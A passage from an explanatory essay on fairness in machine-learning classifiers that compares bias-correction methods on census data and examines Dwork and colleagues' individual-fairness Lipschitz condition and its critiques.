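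The method they recommend, the shifted decision boundary, uses the classifier's confidence in each decision. Normally the classifier approves everyone who scores above a cut-off. This method lowers the cut-off for the protected group until the two groups' approval rates match, so the extra loans go to the teals who had come closest to approval. It should lose less accuracy than random relabelling because a classifier makes most of its mistakes near the cut-off. The bank can also choose how far to move the cut-off without retraining the classifier.

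Fish and colleagues tried both methods on the census data with sex as the protected attribute. The table shows their results for logistic regression, averaged over ten runs, and two results they copied from earlier papers. It also includes their new measure, resilience to random bias, for which higher is better.

| Method | Error | Bias | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified logistic regression | 0.148 | 0.197 | 0.465 |
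| Random relabelling | 0.208 | 0.004 | 0.470 |
| Shifted decision boundary | 0.180 | 0.006 | 0.540 |
| Learning Fair Representations (2013) | 0.230 | 0.002 | not measured |
| Discrimination-aware decision tree (2010) | 0.160 | 0.009 | not measured |

Random relabelling nearly eliminated the bias and had a lower error than Learning Fair Representations, a published method whose lead author, Richard Zemel, also co-wrote *Fairness Through Awareness*. That method was easy to beat, since a classifier that predicts "no" for everyone has an error of 0.24 and no bias. The decision-tree method did better than both methods that Fish and colleagues tested, but they couldn't rerun it, so they had no resilience figure for it.

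The error rates can also be used to estimate roughly how many of the women given extra positive labels were high earners. To close the gap, either method has to give positive labels to additional women who make up about 6.5% of everyone in the file. Each extra label corrects an error if the woman is a high earner and creates one if she is not. Random relabelling raised the overall error by 6.0 percentage points, which implies that only about one in 25 of these women was a high earner. The shifted boundary raised it by 3.2 points, which implies about one in four. If the labels were loans and high earners were the people who repay, random relabelling would have given the bank a very poor record of lending to women.

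### Resilience to random bias

That calculation assumes that the recorded labels are correct, which a study of biased data cannot safely assume. Fish and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their own bias. They gave each person a new attribute with two equally likely values, assigned at random so that it had nothing to do with income, and treated one value as the protected group. Then they randomly changed 20% of that group's positive labels to negative and trained each algorithm on the altered data. An algorithm's resilience is the share of people it labels positive among the group's members whose original labels were positive.

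On this measure, random relabelling was no better than the unmodified classifier. The scores of 0.465 and 0.470 differ by less than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.01. The shifted boundary's lead of 0.07 is much larger than that. The measure therefore distinguished the shifted boundary, a sensible method, from random relabelling, a careless one, which bias alone could not do.

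The scores are harder to interpret individually. The measure counts everyone in the group whose original label was positive, including the 80% whose labels were not flipped. A classifier that misses many high earners for reasons unrelated to the added bias will therefore score badly, and one that approves the whole group will score 1. Fish and colleagues do not report the rates when no labels are flipped, so a reader cannot tell how much of the shortfall from 1 comes from the added bias.

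They describe that bias as "comparatively mild" and call resilience a necessary but not sufficient condition for fairness to individuals. A short calculation shows how mild it is. If 70% of the people with a certain profile earn over $50,000, flipping a fifth of the positive labels lowers the recorded share to 56%, and a classifier with plenty of data will still predict the positive label. The share drops below half only for profiles where it was originally between 50% and 62.5%.

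Because the flips are random, the positive labels that remain are also a representative sample of the original ones. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) uses this fact to prove that a learner can sometimes correct for the bias completely by equalizing the groups' error rates among people with positive recorded labels, which is half of the equal-error-rates criterion. Under certain conditions, the most accurate classifier that meets this requirement on the biased data is also the best one for the true data. These conditions include that the two groups are equally qualified and that the disadvantaged group is not too large. The proof would not cover loan officers who turned down the best teals, or all those from one district, because the remaining labels would then be unrepresentative.

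The results are weaker on the German credit dataset, which has only 1,000 people. Fish and colleagues treated those under 25 as the protected group. With AdaBoost, random relabelling and the shifted boundary had nearly equal resilience (0.863 and 0.860), but random relabelling had lower error (0.243 against 0.275). They considered the dataset too small for a significant conclusion.

The results on the paper's third dataset, of single people's household incomes, are also inconclusive. Random relabelling should bring the bias close to zero by construction, but the paper reports a bias of 0.30 with logistic regression, about twice the unmodified classifier's, without explaining why. It also gives two different resilience scores for another boosting method on the census data, 0.517 and 0.432. The paper's best evidence is the large difference between random relabelling and the shifted boundary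 on the census data, which also appeared with AdaBoost (0.466 against 0.546).

Later work suggests that methods designed in good faith can also treat individuals arbitrarily. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) applied several such methods to five datasets, tuned them to similar accuracy and fairness, and recorded whose outcomes each one changed. On every dataset, of the people whose outcomes were changed by at least one method, under 9% had them changed by every method. This is a strict test of agreement, since one unusual method is enough to make the overlap small.

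Krco and colleagues also ran each method ten times. On the census data, one method aimed at parity changed the outcomes of about 19% of people in an average run, but only 0.06% had their outcomes changed in all ten. Whether such a method helped a particular woman depended largely on chance, much as it does under random relabelling. Another method, which has no random element and changes the classifier's least confident predictions, changed the outcomes of the same 11% every time.

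## Treating similar individuals similarly

Kun ended his post by mentioning an alternative from *Fairness Through Awareness*, that "similar individuals are treated similarly", which he said he would cover in a future post. He apparently never did. In November 2025, Math ∩ Programming's *fairness* page still listed only the two posts from 2015.

The idea goes back to Aristotle, who thought justice required treating like cases alike. Dwork and colleagues made it precise enough for a computer to enforce.

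### The Lipschitz condition

Their definition starts from a similarity metric, a function d that gives the distance between any two people for a particular task. A distance of 0 means that two people are alike for that task. A classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and it is fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here D is the total variation distance, which, with two outcomes, is the difference between the two people's chances of a loan. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%. At distance 0 their chances must be equal, and at distance 1 they can differ by any amount. Mathematicians call this limit a Lipschitz condition.

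The condition rules out most sharp cut-offs. Suppose a bank lends to everyone with a credit score of at least 620, and the metric counts a ten-point difference as a distance of 0.1. Applicants with scores of 615 and 625 are only 0.1 apart, but the first has no chance of a loan and the second is certain to get one. To comply, the bank would have to raise the chance of a loan gradually over at least 100 points and decide by lottery for applicants in that range. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, cites a related objection that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age.

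A limit on the difference between two people's probabilities is weak when the outcome is rare, as it was for parity. At distance 0.1, one student may have a 5% chance of a university place and a similar student none. Dwork and colleagues also offer a version that limits the ratio of the probabilities. They suggest it because the first version needs distances scaled from about 0 for similar people to about 1 for very dissimilar ones, but limiting the ratio also helps with rare outcomes. At distance 0.1, one person's probability of any outcome can be at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, times the other's, so the similar student's chance would have to be between about 4.5% and 5.5%.

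### Finding the best fair classifier

Many classifiers meet the condition, including a lottery. The bank can find the one that minimises its average expected loss by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The unknowns are each applicant's chances of each outcome, and every pair of applicants adds a constraint. A thousand applicants make 499,500 pairs, which a computer can still handle.

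Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $4,000. Anna has a 90% chance of repaying, so a loan to her earns $500 on average. Ben has a 75% chance, so a loan to him loses $250 on average. If the metric is the difference between their chances of repaying, the distance between them is 0.15. The bank then does best by lending to Anna for certain and to Ben with 85% probability, which lowers its expected profit from $500 to $287.50.

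If Ben's chance of repaying is 60%, a loan to him loses $1,000 on average, and the distance between him and Anna is 0.3. The bank does best by refusing Ben and giving Anna a 30% chance of a loan. The condition limits the gap between their chances of getting a loan, but the bank can meet it by lowering Anna's chance.

Dwork and colleagues did not want to rely on the company's good faith. Their example is an advertising network that sorted web visitors into 66 categories. Capital One used these categories to decide which credit card to show each visitor. In their scheme, the network would assign the categories under the Lipschitz condition. Capital One could state its preferred assignments but could not override the condition. If it then chose cards using only the categories, its choices would meet the condition too.

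The condition prevents the self-fulfilling prophecy if the metric is good enough. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 applicants in each group would repay, and the bank made 30 loans to each group. Suppose the metric puts everyone who would repay at distance 0 from each other. If all the bank's loans to non-teals go to people who would repay, each creditworthy non-teal has a 75% chance of a loan, so each creditworthy teal must also have a 75% chance. Creditworthy teals would have only a 30% chance if the bank chose teals at random, and no chance if it chose only teals who would default.

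Reverse tokenism fails for the same reason. The bank can't single out Martha as a token, because to lower her chance of a loan it would have to lower the chance for all 80 creditworthy applicants. It still refuses a quarter of them, so she could be refused by chance.

### When the condition implies parity

Suppose an auditor can pair every teal with a different non-teal at a distance of 0.05, with nobody left over. The chances within each pair differ by at most 0.05, so the average chances of the two groups do too. The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit on this difference.

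That smallest average is the earthmover distance, named after the work of shovelling one pile of earth into the shape of another. It also covers groups of different sizes, by splitting people into fractions. Dwork and colleagues proved that if no two people are more than 1 apart, the limit is exact:

largest possible bias of a Lipschitz classifier = earthmover distance between the groups

The condition therefore guarantees parity when the groups are similar in the ways that matter for the task. When they differ in those ways, a Lipschitz classifier can be very biased.

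Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with two clusters of people who will see an advertisement for a loan. Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 are teals. The low-credit cluster contains 90 teals and 90 others, and the high-credit cluster contains 10 teals and 810 others. People are at distance 0 from everyone in their own cluster and at distance 1 from everyone in the other.

A bank can offer better terms to everyone in the high-credit cluster and nobody else. Then 90% of non-teals but only 10% of teals get the better offer, so the bias is 0.8. This equals the earthmover distance, because turning one group's distribution into the other's requires moving 80% of it from one cluster to the other.

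Requiring parity as well leaves the bank almost no choice. The bias is 0.8 times the difference between the two clusters' chances, so exact parity forces the bank to give everyone the same chance. With an ε of 0.05, the two chances must differ by less than 6.25 percentage points.

Without parity, a hostile bank could replace the low-credit cluster's offer with a message that drives people away. It would lose 90 of its 100 potential teal customers but only 90 of the 900 others. Dwork and colleagues say their definition prevents this kind of cut-off, but they concede that it may not when the groups are far apart.

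### Fair affirmative action

For such cases they propose "fair affirmative action", which imposes parity, keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxes it between groups. One reason they give is that information about distances between groups may be less reliable than information about distances within them. The procedure has three steps:

1. Match each teal with one or more non-teals, so that the teals as a whole are spread evenly over the non-teals at the least total distance. Similar teals must get similar matches.
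2. Solve the linear program for the non-teals alone, counting the bank's losses on the teals matched with them.
3. Give each teal the average chances of their matches.

In the two-cluster example, the 10 high-credit teals match with high-credit non-teals. To spread the teals evenly, each of the 90 low-credit teals must also put eight-ninths of their match on high-credit non-teals. The table shows each group's chance of the better offer if the program gives that offer only to high-credit non-teals in the second step.

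| Rule | High-credit people | Low-credit non-teals | Low-credit teals | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz condition alone, worst case | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.8 |
| Lipschitz condition and exact parity, for example | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Fair affirmative action | 100% | 0% | 89% | 0 |

The low-credit non-teals can reasonably object, because teals at distance 0 from them have an 89% chance. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest violation for each member of the protected group, averaged over the group, is at most the average distance of the matches. Here that limit is 0.8, so it offers little protection. The compromise works better when the groups are closer together. Unlike parity alone, it also matches the strongest teals with the strongest non-teals where it can, which makes a self-fulfilling prophecy harder to arrange.

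### What the condition permits

A bank that refuses everyone satisfies the condition. Fleisher gives the example of a university that rejects every applicant, and argues that capable applicants could rightly call this unfair even though nobody similar fared better. One could reply that they have suffered a different kind of injustice and that fairness is only about comparisons. Fleisher answers that it seems apt to call the rejection unfair, and that a definition which permits it is less useful for making machine learning ethical. He is right that individual fairness can't be a complete definition. But this is no reason to prefer parity or equal error rates, which a university that rejects everyone also satisfies.

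The condition can also allow a bank to favour worse applicants over better ones. Räz (2022) proved this for classifiers that produce scores in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*. For example, a bank could take a fair score from 0 to 100 and "fold" it between 60 and 80. Scores below 60 stay the same, scores from 60 to 80 become scores from 60 down to 40, and scores above 80 fall by 40.

| Original score | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
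|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded score | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

No two people are further apart than before, so the new score still meets the condition. But a person who had 80 now ranks below one who had 60. If most people between 60 and 80 are teals, the bank will prefer the less creditworthy teals, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy. So the condition prevents arbitrary choices between similar people, but it doesn't always prevent a systematic preference for worse applicants.

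Folding also harms non-teals, including everyone who scored above 80, so it makes sense only for a bank that cares more about hurting teals than about those losses. If the two groups have the same distribution of scores, folding hurts both equally. Räz considers requiring the score to preserve the order of applicants, which would prevent folding, but not every task has such an order.

The metric is easier to abuse. Räz points out that if everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else, every classifier passes, including one that refuses all teals. A bank with detailed data could even defend this metric, because it could find some difference between any two applicants.

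### Choosing the metric

Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to a metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They imagined that a regulator might impose a metric or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They also noted that lenders already use credit scores this way. But a credit score may have the same problem as biased training labels. If unfairly high interest caused teals to default, their scores would put them far from equally careful non-teals.

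Choosing a similarity metric remains an unsolved problem. In the Harvard lecture notes *Fairness in Machine Learning*, de Raaij (2026) writes that it is unclear which features a metric should include, and that the choice will probably differ from case to case.

Fleisher argues that choosing a metric requires already knowing what is fair. He compares two universities that train classifiers on their own past admissions. One has favoured white applicants. The other has added points to Black applicants' SAT scores, partly because they typically have less access to test preparation. It therefore considers a Black applicant with 1250 similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each classifier satisfies the condition under some metric, and we can't determine which metric is right from the idea of similarity.

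This makes individual fairness circular as a definition, but it can still be useful. Fleisher allows that once people have made moral judgments, a metric can combine them and the condition can identify decisions that conflict with them. Parity also needs prior judgments, since someone has to choose the protected group and the tolerance.

Fleisher also argues that some tasks have no accurate metric, because the values involved have no common measure. In one example, an admissions committee cannot decide between Bridget, who volunteered for charity, and Claire, who won science competitions, when both have an SAT score of 1300. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320, but the committee still can't decide. Fleisher takes this to mean that Bridget is exactly as far from an ideal applicant as Claire was before the retake, and as Claire is now. But Claire's higher score moves her closer to the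 ideal, so no metric can make all three comparisons true.

This argument is less convincing, because a committee may be unable to choose between two people even if they aren't equally far from an ideal. A rough metric may also be good enough, since 20 SAT points would change the permitted difference in admission chances very little. The committee would still have to decide how to weigh charity work against science prizes, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

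### Learning the metric from experts

A bank could try to infer a metric from experts' judgments instead of writing one down. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) use questions of the form "is i more similar to j or k?", which are often easier to answer than questions about how similar two people are. An earlier method by Christina Ilvento also used such questions, but it required some numerical distances and perfect answers, whereas the new method allows for mistakes.

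It makes two main assumptions. One is that the metric is a Mahalanobis distance, which describes each person by a list of numbers and has the form

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ K (x − y))

The matrix K determines how much each feature, or combination of features, counts. Olson and colleagues assume that only a few combinations matter. The other assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, describes how experts make mistakes:

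Pr[expert answers j] = 1 / (1 + exp(d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²))

If j and k are equally far from i, the expert is equally likely to answer j or k. If the squared distance to j is 3 less than the squared distance to k, the expert answers j about 95% of the time.

The algorithm first roughly estimates K from the overall pattern of answers, then improves the estimate in small steps by gradient descent. The first estimate matters because gradient descent might not converge quickly from a poor starting point. Olson and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the data, the error in K after T steps with n people is at most a constant times e^−T + 1/n.

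The proof assumes that experts answer a fixed share of all possible questions, and the number of possible questions grows with the cube of the number of people. The experiments on synthetic data used 120 people and about half of the possible questions, which required roughly 840,000 answers. Few organisations could get that many from human experts.

No human experts took part in the experiments. Some experiments used real data on employment, credit card default and diabetes, but even in these Olson and colleagues generated the "true" metric at random and simulated the experts' answers with the Bradley-Terry model. The algorithm quickly came close to the true metric. They then trained neural networks to be fair under the learned metric, and the networks' fairness scores under the learned and true metrics differed by less than 1%. This is good evidence that the method works if experts behave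 as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

Learning the "true" metric from experts' answers doesn't show that their judgments are fair, because that metric is whatever their answers reflect. If the experts consider teal-haired applicants unlike others with the same finances, the metric will give weight to hair colour, and with more answers the algorithm will learn that prejudice more precisely. Fleisher had warned that combining many people's judgments removes random errors but not biases they share. He recommends also checking the results with group measures such as statistical parity. The bank could also ask experts the same question twice, changing only an applicant's hair colour, though this would miss a prejudice against the district where most teal-haired people live.

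### Whether the two ideals conflict

Suppose an employer changes its hiring model so that more women get interviews, and a rejected man points out that some of those women have qualifications very similar to his. He seems to have an individual fairness complaint against a policy based on parity. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the real disagreement is about why the groups differ.

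If a college believes that unjust obstacles lowered one group's SAT scores by 100 points, it can treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other. The same belief could lead it to adopt statistical parity. If it thinks the gap reflects free choices, it can use unadjusted scores, or a group measure that requires its predictions to be equally reliable for both groups. Binns concludes that either belief can support an individual measure or a group measure.

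He is right that the principles are compatible, but the earthmover theorem shows that the measures can still conflict. Adding 100 points guarantees parity only if the two groups then have the same distribution of scores. If the obstacles lower some people's scores by 50 points and others' by 150, a uniform adjustment will usually leave a gap between the groups.

The measures also differ in the evidence needed to show a violation. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that an individual notion of fairness should compare people, and that any violation should be provable with finite evidence. Under the Lipschitz condition, a rejected teal applicant can show a violation by pointing to one similar applicant who had a much better chance, whereas showing a violation of parity requires the rates for whole groups.

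Ben-David and colleagues also think that an individual notion of fairness should have a direction, for example through a ranking of the possible decisions. The Lipschitz condition has no direction. It treats the two people symmetrically, so it doesn't show which of them the bank has wronged. For loans the ranking is obvious. Getting evidence is the harder problem for the refused teal, because the condition applies to the chances the bank gave each applicant, and applicants normally learn only whether they got the loan.
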